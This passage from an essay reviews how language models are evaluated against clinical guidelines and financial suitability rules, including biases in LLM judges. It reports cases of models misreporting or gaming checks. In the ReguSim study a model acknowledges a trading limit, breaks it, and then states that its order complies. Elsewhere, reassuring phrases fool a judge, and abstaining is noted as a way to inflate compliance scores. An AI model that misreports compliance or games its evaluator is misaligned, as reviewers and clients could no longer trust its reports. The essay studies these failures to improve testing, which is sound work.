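A judge's mistakes may also favour particular models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them.

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher, and the smallest Qwen model 0.32 places higher. Judges favoured answers from the two models in their own family by an average of 1.27 places,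 but this figure includes their own answers, so it doesn't show how much they favoured the other model's.

Hiding the names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly. Removing the five scoring criteria barely changed it. The most likely explanation is that models give higher scores to familiar style, formatting and kinds of reasoning. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so the results show that the judges' scores differ systematically, but not which judge's scores are closest to a doctor's.

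A conformity test usually checks whether one answer meets one rule, which should depend less on taste than ranking eight answers does. Rhodes and Singer looked for favouritism in that setting and found little. Replacing their Anthropic judge with a Google or OpenAI judge changed the two Claude models' scores, relative to the average change for all models, by between −0.017 and +0.045. But that result covers only two models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference even in grading against a rubric. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a developer that made none of the models in the test.

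### Length and the right phrases

Longer answers also rank higher. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain was as much as 3 places. Longer answers may be more complete, and we can't tell how much of the gain they deserved without the physicians' verdicts. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some judges gave long responses high scores even when they were paired with unrelated questions. A tester can check for this by adding harmless padding to some answers and seeing whether their grades rise.

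Wording that sounds compliant may be a greater danger, since developers could unintentionally train a model to produce it. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested whether judges could tell if invented cryptoasset advertisements met one of two FCA standards: the rule that promotions must be "fair, clear and not misleading", or the Consumer Duty. On ordinary Consumer Duty cases, an open model with 120 billion parameters was right 74% of the time. Sarkar then added reassuring statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to advertisements that broke the rules. The model's accuracy fell to 27%, meaning it passed almost three-quarters of these advertisements.

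The same trick hardly affected the judge's accuracy on the "fair, clear and not misleading" cases, where it fell from 96% to 92%. When Sarkar added a judge from another developer, agreement between the two (kappa) was 0.86 on reworded cases under that rule but only 0.16 on the doctored Consumer Duty cases. There were only 28 doctored cases, and Sarkar alone set the labelling rules, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the weakness is serious for suitability. An AI adviser that put Anna Reid's whole pension in shares could write that she can absorb a total loss, and a judge that saw only the recommendation could not tell whether that was true. The judge needs her actual finances and an instruction to check every such statement against them.

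### Grading by panel

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. In the simplest version, three judges grade each answer and the majority decides. If each has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and their mistakes are unrelated, the panel's sensitivity rises to 0.97 and its specificity to 0.99. The panel wrongly flags 0.7% of conforming answers, down from 5% for a single judge, which would make the correction far more useful for rare violations.

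In practice, the judges' mistakes are related. Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to misgrade the same borderline answers. *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves, even from other families. A panel with a judge from each developer may therefore still share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, which a majority vote would not correct.

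A panel therefore needs the same check against experts as a single judge, with sensitivity and specificity calculated from its combined verdicts. Disagreement within the panel is useful because it identifies the answers that most need an expert. The experts should also grade some answers twice, because the correction formula treats their verdicts as the truth. If two oncologists choose the same treatment for only 7 patients in 11, some of the judge's apparent mistakes will be the experts' mistakes.

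## How well language models follow clinical guidelines

Language models have scored from 11% to 94% in tests on clinical guidelines, and much of the difference comes from what the models had to do. Wang and Chen (2025) reported the highest score in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, recommendations from the American Heart Association and asked whether evidence supported each one. Unell and colleagues reported the lowest score. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the notes of lung cancer patients and asked which treatment the guideline recommends.

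The first task is easier because somebody has already written down the recommended action. Even so, most of the small model's mistakes were on weak recommendations. Its score fell to 56% on questions from guidelines written as ordinary prose, and it got only 32% right when the correct answer was "no".

### Written cases and multiple-choice questions

Fast, Adams and colleagues published an early benchmark, AMEGA (Autonomous Medical Evaluation for Guideline Adherence), in 2024. It has 20 patient scenarios with 135 open-ended questions and a checklist of 1,337 weighted elements, about ten per question, so an answer can earn partial credit. The scenarios cover 13 specialties, so most specialties have only one or two patients.

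AMEGA is still useful for comparing versions of one system. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that retrieves guideline passages and checks each factual claim in its answer. Its developers used AMEGA's checklist to compare answers before and after those checks.

MedGUIDE (2025) has 7,747 questions drawn from 55 cancer decision trees and accepts only one choice for each. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on it, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 64.4%. Five models with special medical training scored between 17% and 47%, but most such models were built on older general models, so the result doesn't show that medical training made them worse.

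GPT-4.1's score doesn't mean that it would get 64% of cancer decisions right. Six annotators rated 500 sample questions for clinical quality, and their ratings trained the model that filtered the rest. One annotator was a third-year medical student and the others came from biology and population health, which may help explain why some faulty questions survived. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), which compares language models with guideline logic run as software, points out that MedGUIDE tests only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

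### Finding the answer in a patient's notes

GPT-4.1 matched the oncologist's treatment for only 30% of patients in CancerGUIDE, less than half its score on MedGUIDE. Both benchmarks use guidelines from the same US cancer network, but a MedGUIDE question gives the relevant facts in a paragraph, while each patient's notes in CancerGUIDE averaged about 55,000 characters. The oncologists' answers in CancerGUIDE included 48 different final treatments.

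GPT-5 matched the oncologist for 32% of patients at its minimal reasoning setting, 36% at medium and 34% at high. These differences are within the margin of error, so letting it reason for longer did not clearly help. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, since the oncologists often disagreed with each other.

### CPGBench and the recommendation nobody asked for

MedGUIDE and CancerGUIDE cover only cancer, while CPGBench (March 2026) covers all 24 medical specialties recognised in the United States. To build it, Tan and colleagues collected 6,115 documents from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. GPT-4o filtered out weaker documents, such as consensus statements, and the researchers dropped everything published before 2015, which left 3,418 guidelines containing 32,155 recommendations. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrote the conversations for these recommendations.

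The eight models had to find the recommendation in the full conversation and name the guideline it came from. In a separate test, they wrote the clinician's next reply without being told to follow a guideline, so they had to bring up the recommendation on their own.

| Model | Found the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the recommendation | Gave it, safety-critical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
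| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| Huatuo-o1 7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

All eight models were much better at finding a recommendation than at giving it. The gap was wider for the 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, which every model found more often but gave less often. The models were also poor at naming guidelines from memory, so a doctor checking an answer cannot rely on the title a model gives.

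Some models gave recommendations found in guidelines published after the models' release. Tan and colleagues read 20 such answers from GPT-4o. In some cases, the new guideline repeated an old recommendation, such as yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or over. Other recommendations, such as encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help, needed no special knowledge. A good score on a recent guideline therefore doesn't show that a model has learned what changed in it.

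### What a score of zero means

In the last two columns of the table, an answer scored 1 if it contained the target recommendation and 0 otherwise, so a sound answer could score 0. For example, NICE recommends that someone who has had weight-loss surgery and is planning a pregnancy contact their surgical unit for advice on folic acid and other nutrients. A reply consisting of a question about which supplements they were taking and a suggestion to see an obstetrician would score 0. So would a sensible first question, even if the model gave the recommendation in its next reply.

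This probably matters a good deal, since the judge model failed many answers that human graders gave half marks. The range of 22% to 63% is therefore the share of answers that gave one specific recommendation, and a doctor would probably find a higher share reasonable.

The measure can also give scores that are too high, because a long list of suggestions is more likely to include the target. Clinicians gave full marks for clinical soundness to only 44% of the conversations they reviewed. The others often lost marks because the simulated clinician had left out risks or alternative treatments.

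When a hospital needs a system to raise a recommendation every time, a score of zero is still useful because it shows that the model failed to raise it in at least one plausible conversation. The hospital can then write more cases to find out how often this happens.

### A model and a tumour board against the same guideline

Hospitals often decide cancer treatment at a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a plan. Most studies with real patients compare a model's recommendations with the board's decisions. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) instead scored both the model and the board against the same guidelines.

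The study included 30 randomly selected patients from a German university hospital, ten each with pancreatic, stomach and colorectal cancer. The board had discussed what to do next for each patient after surgery. A surgical oncologist wrote down what the German guideline in force on the day of the meeting recommended for each patient. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, was given a summary of each case and the guideline documents, without web access. It answered three times on different days, and the majority answer counted.

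Full concordance required the right overall strategy and the right details, such as the type of regimen and its duration. The model and the board each achieved this for 21 of the 30 patients, or 70%. The model got a detail wrong for four patients and the main strategy wrong for five.

| | Board fully concordant | Board deviated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fully concordant | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Model deviated | 4 | 5 | 9 |
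| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

With only 30 patients, the 95% interval for each score runs from about 52% to 83%, so the equal scores don't show that the model is as good as the board. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that both tended to deviate in the same difficult cases. The table only weakly supports this. Both were fully concordant for 17 patients, and we would expect about 15 if they had deviated independently.

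The model did worst on colorectal cancer, where it was fully concordant for only five of ten patients. Treatment after surgery for this cancer depends on factors such as molecular markers and high-risk tumour features, and the guideline sometimes allows a choice between chemotherapy and monitoring. Across all three cancers, 14 individual answers had the wrong main strategy, and six of these recommended further treatment where the guideline made it optional. Some of the six may not be real violations, because an answer key with one recommendation per patient can count an answer as wrong even when the guideline permits it.

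The board probably also knew more about the patients than the model did. The patient characteristics list other illnesses for only nine of the 30 patients, and a written summary can leave out how frail a patient is or what treatment they would accept. One oncologist wrote the answer key, and another oncologist's key might have given both the board and the model somewhat different scores.

### Why agreement with a board is a different measure

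Agreement with a board's decisions does not measure how well a model follows a guideline, because the board may have good reasons to depart from it. Unell and colleagues point out that real treatment decisions also reflect patients' preferences, the available drugs, local protocols and doctors' experience. If Krollmann and colleagues had used the board's decisions as the answer key, the model would probably have lost marks on four patients for following the guideline. It could also have gained marks by copying one of the board's deviations.

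Agreement can also be high because some decisions are much more common than others. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 107 cases of pancreatic, bile duct and related cancers from a Korean hospital in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*. The models had to choose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, monitoring and further tests. Their first answers matched the multidisciplinary board's in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases.

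The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases (72%), so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board in only one case fewer than the best model. Jo and colleagues coded combined plans by their first treatment, so chemotherapy followed by possible surgery also counted as chemotherapy.

They also reported F1 scores for each treatment. For surgery, F1 combines the share of a model's recommendations that the board agreed with and the share of the board's decisions that the model matched. A perfect score is 1. The models scored 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy but only 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery. The program that always chose chemotherapy would score zero for surgery, so the models did better than the overall agreement suggests, but they were still unreliable on whether to operate.

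In 17 cases, none of the four models agreed with the board. This was more common for recurrent cancer, cancer already under treatment, and tumours in the pancreas. It also seemed more common when the board's specialists had disagreed among themselves, although there were few such cases and the estimate is very uncertain. If the board was divided, a model's disagreement with its decision is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

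Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, asked oncologists to rate agreement with the board and with the guideline separately. The study covered 151 patients who came to a hospital in Bosnia and Herzegovina between 2020 and 2024. For each patient, the researchers uploaded the US and European melanoma guidelines for the year of diagnosis. This is fairer than using the latest edition, which could penalize the board or the model for missing a recommendation that did not yet exist.

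Four oncologists rated each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which model had written it. For agreement with the board, about 94% of ratings were 3 or 4 for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 Thinking, compared with about 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. For conformity with the guideline, ChatGPT-5 Thinking had a median rating of 4 and the other three models had a median of 3.

These ratings are hard to compare with Krollmann and colleagues' 70%, because an oncologist could agree with a recommendation that had some details wrong. The board had also recommended surgery alone for 68% of the patients, so many of the decisions may have been straightforward. The published ratings for guideline conformity are medians and ranges, which don't show how many answers conformed. Where access to immunotherapy is limited, a model that follows the guideline may also disagree with a board that recommends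 what the hospital can provide.

### What happens when the model has the text

Giving a model the guideline usually helps, but the gain is hard to predict. When Li and colleagues put the correct decision tree in the prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose from 64% to 77%, and that of Meditron 70B, a medical model, rose from 25% to 49%. Two of the 17 models barely changed, and the best score with the tree was 78%. Training models on the trees instead improved most of them only slightly.

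One of the questions described a 16-year-old with a bone cancer called Ewing sarcoma, whose lung metastases had disappeared on the scan after treatment, and asked whether to consider radiation to the whole lung. The guideline recommends considering it. Without the tree, GPT-4.1 instead recommended continuing chemotherapy with palliative surgery, and gave a long and plausible explanation for this wrong answer. With the tree, it chose to consider the radiation.

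Adding documents to a prompt helps much less when the right one is missing. Wang and Chen retested questions that their models had answered wrongly, adding different documents to the prompt. GPT-5 got 79% of them right when given the summary of the study behind the question. It got 23% right with the three most relevant summaries from a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers. The search excluded the original study, so the 23% applies to cases where retrieval finds related material but misses the source. With random summaries it got 10% right, about what asking again would produce by chance.

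Choosing the right text was easy in MedGUIDE, where Li and colleagues trained a small model that picked the correct decision tree from the patient's description 98% of the time. But the model had only a small set of cancer trees to choose from, while a hospital's collection may contain thousands of guidelines, some in several editions.

In a larger patient study, a model given the guideline agreed with the tumor board much more often than a different model without it, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from the guideline. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models on 300 patients in Turkey. Google's Gemini 2.5 received a full set of US colorectal cancer guidelines with every case and fully agreed with the board for 81.7% of patients. MedGemma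 27B, a smaller medical model from Google, had no guideline and fully agreed for 57.0% or 62.3%, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed.

The researchers could not run MedGemma with such a long prompt on their own computers. Gemini may therefore have done better because it had the guideline, because it was a stronger model, or both. Running Gemini on the same patients without the guideline would have shown how much the guideline contributed. The researchers again used the board's decisions as the answer key, so the figures don't measure how closely Gemini followed the guideline.

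### The same case, asked again

Language models produce their answers partly at random, so a doctor who asks the same question twice may get two different recommendations. Jo and colleagues gave each model every case four times, in separate sessions. Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8% of cases on average, and GPT-4o's in 30.2%. The models chose from only five broad treatments, so a different answer meant a different treatment, such as surgery instead of chemotherapy. Which model agreed best with the board depended on whether the researchers counted the first answer or the most common one.

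Krollmann and colleagues also tested their 30 patients against European and US guidelines, which gave 90 combinations of patient and guideline. All three runs agreed in 61 of them (68%). Taking the majority answer did not improve results for the German guideline, where 70% of majority answers were fully concordant, compared with 74% of individual answers. A test should report both how often single answers conform and how often repeated answers agree, because a doctor will usually ask only once.

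Disagreement between runs can also help find errors when expert labels are scarce. Unell and colleagues had each model answer the same case several times, then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a recommendation was correct, based on how often the model agreed with itself and with other models. On average across models, the classifier scored a correct recommendation above an incorrect one about 80% of the time. Agreement between different models was the most useful signal. Llama 3.3 70B somewhat inflates the average, because it was wrong so often that its errors were easy to predict.

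The classifier needed some expert labels for training. Without labels, checking for inconsistent answers caught about 40% of the models' errors. Most of the rest were presumably mistakes that a model repeated every time, which this method cannot find. A hospital could therefore have doctors review cases where the answers disagree, but it should also have them check some cases where the answers agree.

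Unell and colleagues also estimated each model's overall score without expert labels. If at least 90% of a model's answers to a case agreed, they treated the most common answer as correct. Otherwise, they counted the case as wrong. The estimates ranked the models almost as the oncologists' labels did (rank correlation 0.88), with a typical error of 8 percentage points. The result is promising but comes from only eight sets of scores, three of them from GPT-5 at different settings. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would get a perfect estimate, so the method can't replace expert labels in a test that decides whether a system is safe to use.

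### Country and rare disease

A model may know one country's guidelines better than another's. In CPGBench, GPT-5 was the best at naming guidelines from most regions, but the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were better at naming those from mainland China. Four of the eight models correctly named none of the guidelines from a small European society for digestive disorders. Where a recommendation came from had less effect on whether models could find it in a conversation, and every model found more than half of the recommendations from each region.

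A hospital should therefore test a system on the guidelines its own doctors use. Results also varied by specialty, and no model gave the guideline's recommendation in more than 55% of cases in either radiology or thoracic surgery.

Models have less text to learn from about rare diseases. In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, Yasser, Barakat and colleagues (2026) tested five models on anaplastic thyroid cancer, which is rare and very aggressive. Three experienced surgeons scored the models' answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Median accuracy scores ranged from 4.0 for ChatGPT 4.1 to 4.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

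These scores may be high partly because the surgeons accepted any answer that matched at least one of three guidelines, which disagree on points such as radiation doses and when to operate. The researchers did not ask the same models about a common cancer, so the study can't show how much rarity affected the answers. The prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, but none did in any of the 350 answers, although some were wrong or incomplete.

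Wang and Chen give more direct evidence that models know less about obscure topics. They tested GPT-5 on questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical question. It answered 59% of questions correctly for the least-cited reviews and 79% for those with more than 100 citations. The age of the reviews did not explain the difference. Research on a rare disease will often have few citations, so giving the model the guideline is probably more important for rare diseases.

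### Which models the studies tested

The patient studies published in 2026 mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025.

| Study | What the models answered | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Krollmann and colleagues | 30 gastrointestinal cancer cases | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Jo and colleagues | 107 liver, bile duct and pancreas cases | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Babic and colleagues | 151 melanoma cases | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
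| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | 300 colorectal cancer cases | Gemini 2.5, MedGemma 27B |
| Yasser and colleagues | 70 questions on thyroid cancer | ChatGPT 4.1, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking is the only one of these models released in 2026, and its result comes from 30 patients at one hospital. Newer models may follow guidelines better, but these studies can't show by how much. A hospital choosing a system now would have to run its own test.

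In 2025 an international group published CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it report details that others need to repeat the study, such as the model and version, the prompts, how and when they asked their questions, and how they defined a good answer.

These details can be hard to obtain from consumer chatbots. Yasser and colleagues could report only the dates on which they used the models, because the companies did not disclose the exact versions. Jo and colleagues did not record the exact date of each question. They also used GPT-5.2 at its default setting, in which OpenAI's software routes questions to a faster or slower version of the model without showing the user which one. They therefore could not say which version had recommended a treatment.

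## How well language models follow suitability rules

Cancer guidelines usually recommend a treatment that a model's answer can be compared with. Suitability rules don't name a portfolio, so researchers have looked at things like which client facts change the model's advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite industry surveys suggesting that more than half of adults in the US and UK have used language models for personal financial guidance.

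### Which client facts decide the portfolio

Ross and Lo gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients. The models were GPT-4o from 2024 and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4. Each profile included the client's age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment experience, time horizon and stated risk tolerance. Each model had to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explain its choice.

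Among real clients, these facts tend to be correlated, so it is hard to tell which one a model responded to. Ross and Lo therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of every fact evenly and combines the facts almost independently. No two of the numerical facts had a correlation above 0.07. But some of the resulting combinations are implausible, such as a 25-year-old with a low income and millions in savings.

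For each type of investment, the researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the AI's allocation from the client's facts. The model for shares explained 88% of the variation in how much GPT-4o put in them, so the facts its predictions depended on are good evidence of what influenced GPT-4o. The table gives the weight of stated risk tolerance in these predictions, as a percentage of the total for all the facts.

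| Model | Shares | Bonds | Cash and savings | Shares, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | 36.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | Liquid assets came first, at 29.8% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo summarise the weights in a concentration score:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

where each s is one fact's weight and the weights add up to 1. Ten facts that counted equally would give 0.1, and a single decisive fact would give 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, almost all of it from risk tolerance (0.882² = 0.778). Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", because a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. The GPT-5.4 models showed less of it, but risk tolerance still had more than half the weight in their allocations to shares.

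Web search reduced the problem in some cases and increased it in others. When the researchers encouraged the model to search but didn't require it, the model searched for only 0.7% of clients.

These weights are averages over all the clients, and they depend on how widely each fact varied. They don't show how far a short horizon lowers the allocation to shares. A model could give the horizon little weight overall and still recommend few shares to clients who need their money soon. The study can't show whether this happens, because its shortest horizon, "1–5 years", groups someone who needs the money next year with someone who can wait five. The results may differ for other companies' models. *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, a 2026 comparison of GPT, Gemini and Llama, found that age, wealth and investment experience affected the three to different degrees.

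### Whether stated risk tolerance should dominate

*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found the same pattern, but drew a more favourable conclusion. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues consider the models' response to stated risk tolerance broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory.

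One standard result in that theory shows why this is a reasonable view. Under simplifying assumptions, the best proportion to hold in risky assets is

proportion = expected return above cash / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

Suppose shares return 4 percentage points more than cash and have a volatility of 16% (a variance of 0.0256). An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should hold about 78% in shares, and one with a risk aversion of 5 about 31%. Age, income and horizon don't appear in the formula, so a model that gave them little weight would be following the theory.

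But the formula assumes that the investor has no wages and no large bill due on a fixed date, and most clients have at least one of these. Suitability rules such as MiFID II also cover a client's ability to take risk, so a model that responds only to willingness meets half of the requirement, even if its financial theory is sound. Ross and Lo's reading is therefore better for judging conformity, although their evidence does not show that any particular portfolio was unsuitable.

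Stated risk tolerance is also an unreliable basis for advice. Ross and Lo cite research showing that investors overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and that people often answer the same question differently when asked again. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) found that when the same client answered the risk question a second time, the AI's recommended allocation moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. That would be £8,000 to £12,800 of Anna Reid's £80,000 pension.

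Making a model less responsive to the client's answer would produce steadier advice, but it would also give less weight to something the client is entitled to decide. The paper instead recommends steadying the advice by learning more about the client, either by asking more questions or by using the client's history.

### Changing one fact at a time

Two hypothetical clients, David and Maria, are both 45, earn the same salary, have £80,000 to invest and call themselves aggressive investors. David won't need the money for 20 years, but Maria needs all of it next year to buy a house. An AI adviser recommends that both put 85% of it in shares.

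If shares fell by 40% and the rest of the portfolio kept its value, David and Maria would each lose £27,200. David would have two decades to recover, but Maria would have only £52,800 for the house. Advisers could reasonably disagree about whether David should hold 85% in shares or 65%, but they would hardly dispute that Maria should hold far less than he does. A tester can check whether a model recommends far less for Maria without knowing the right portfolio for either.

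Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester starts with one client, changes a single fact and checks whether the answer moves as it should. Starting from David, the checks might be:

| Fact changed | What should happen to the allocation to shares |
|---|---|
| Needs the money in 1 year instead of 20 | Falls sharply |
| Has large debts and an insecure job | Falls |
| Describes himself as cautious | Falls |
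| Has a different name, gender or nationality | Stays the same |
| Gives the same facts in a different order | Stays the same |

Models vary their answers, so the tester has to run each version several times. If the allocation typically varies by 8 points between runs (one standard deviation), then with 20 runs of each version the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(8²/20 + 8²/20) ≈ 5 points

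A smaller difference could easily be chance.

Changing the allocation in the right direction is a minimum requirement. An adviser that cut Maria's allocation from 85% to 80% would meet it, but she could still lose £25,600. For clear cases like hers, experts should also agree on a maximum allocation in advance. The tester should repeat the checks with several starting clients, because a model might account for a short investment horizon when the client is cautious but not when the client is aggressive.

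### Rating a client's appetite for risk

*Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts that should make no difference, such as gender and country, affect how language models rate a person's risk appetite. The researchers wrote 43 financial profiles and combined each one with 40 named people, two men and two women from each of ten countries. Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 rated each person's risk appetite on a scale from −14 to 28. The researchers calculated the correct score by adding points for facts such as income, debts and investment strategy.

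Nationality had a small effect. GPT-4o showed the widest gap, with average scores of 10.9 for Chinese clients and 12.0 for Indonesians. Chawla and colleagues conclude that such inconsistencies violate AI and finance regulations. That seems too strong for a gap of about one point on a 42-point scale, and some of that gap could be random variation.

More worryingly, the models made their largest errors with cautious clients, the people who least want risk. The target score for this group was −5, and the models' averages were 7 to 13 points too high. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small scored the average cautious client high enough to count as a moderate investor. For aggressive clients, every model's average was within about 1 point of the target.

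The answer key also has a weakness, because it adds willingness and capacity into one total. A horizon of more than 15 years earns 2 points and a shorter one earns none, so David's and Maria's scores would differ by only 2 points. A model could match this key exactly and still give Maria unsuitable advice.

### Scores on conduct regulation

Rhodes and Singer tested models against 46 conduct obligations taken from FINRA guidance, Articles 24 and 25 of MiFID II, and Regulation Best Interest. On their scale, where 1 means no violations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.795, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.792, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.514 and GPT-4o scored 0.494. The 95% intervals extend about 0.09 either side, so the gap between the Claude models and the other two is unlikely to be due to chance.

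Rhodes and Singer pooled the three regulators' texts and reported no separate scores for them, so a broker can't tell from these results whether GPT-4o mostly broke suitability rules or rules about disclosure and conflicts of interest. An expert's check of a small sample suggested that some of the 46 obligations may not apply to an AI assistant. Rhodes and Singer also ran a shorter test on GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Conduct regulation was one of its two lowest-scoring kinds of document, so the weakness is not confined to older models.

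### Stating a rule and then breaking it

A model may be able to identify the rule that governs a case and still fail to apply it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReguSim* with trading rules, which software can check exactly. Each model managed $100,000 over ten simulated days. The prompt included the rules, such as a ban on trading after a price move of more than 10% in a day, and the software rejected any order that broke them.

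In one session, an older DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. The model would have passed a test that checked only whether it could identify the relevant rule.

Newer models also submitted invalid orders. On average, the software rejected 8.9% of orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% from the Chinese model Kimi K3. But Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions, which Luo and colleagues counted as having no rejections. In sessions where the models traded, the rates work out at roughly 15% for Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 23% for Kimi K3, so Claude Fable had the lowest rate. An AI adviser could likewise improve its compliance score by rarely giving advice.

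Some orders were rejected because the model lacked the cash or because the prompt left out account details they depended on, rather than because the model failed to apply a stated rule. The models also had more orders rejected when prompted to trade aggressively. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% under an aggressive instruction and 3.2% under a conservative one. Prices moved differently in the two groups of sessions, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to test whether an AI adviser follows the rules less carefully for clients who call themselves aggressive.

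### One red line in a whole conversation

A single reply can comply while the rest of the conversation does not. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIJIANBENCH*, had AI advisers talk to simulated investors, whose markets followed real Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026. A judge model read each conversation and looked for five kinds of red-line breach:

- promising returns
- urging risky trades that don't suit the client
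- inventing facts
- using fear or greed to press the client
- asking for passwords or telling the client to bypass safety checks

One breach anywhere sets the conversation's scores for compliance, accuracy and personalisation to zero, along with the adviser's total score, so good returns can't make up for it. In one example, a frightened client has 90% of his money in a single high-risk fund. The adviser tells him to put in his remaining cash and guarantees that he will recover his losses, so the conversation scores zero.

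This strictness makes sense for serious breaches, but it requires an extremely reliable judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean conversations, an adviser that never broke a rule would have a 63% chance of being disqualified after 100 conversations. A judge that rarely flags anything avoids this problem but may miss real breaches. GPT-4o, the judge here, agreed well with experts on compliance (a weighted kappa of 0.80), though less well than two human experts agreed with each other (0.98).

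All eight advisers in the benchmark passed, including a simple program that gave only neutral market information. Passing therefore shows that an adviser avoided gross misconduct, not that its advice was suitable. The simulated investors differed in risk profile, financial literacy and wealth, but the benchmark did not systematically vary when they would need the money.

The advisers' conversation scores were a poor guide to investors' results. DeepSeek V4 scored 81 out of 100 for accurate and personalised content, compared with 56 for a program that applied fixed suitability rules, but on investors' returns and losses DeepSeek scored 64.1 and the program 64.9. Gong and colleagues also base a fifth of the total score on business value, which includes whether clients stay and deposit more money. A regulator should leave that out, because Regulation Best Interest forbids brokers to put their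 own interest first. Giving it no weight did not change which two AI models ranked highest.

### What tests of single answers leave out

Ross and Lo's models received a complete profile and had to return a list of products adding up to 100%. They could not ask questions or decline to advise. A real client is more likely to write two sentences and leave out the most important fact. Anna Reid, for example, might not mention that she has no other savings.

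A tester can check how an adviser handles missing facts by removing one from the profile and simulating a client who reveals it only when asked. The adviser should ask for the fact, and its recommendation should change with the answer. If the fact is essential and the client refuses to give it, the adviser should not recommend a portfolio. The test also needs cases where nothing important is missing, because a system that asks a long list of questions before every answer would pass the others. Ross and Lo cite earlier research in which AI advisers drew out clients' preferences about as well as people did, but gave poor advice when they got those preferences wrong.

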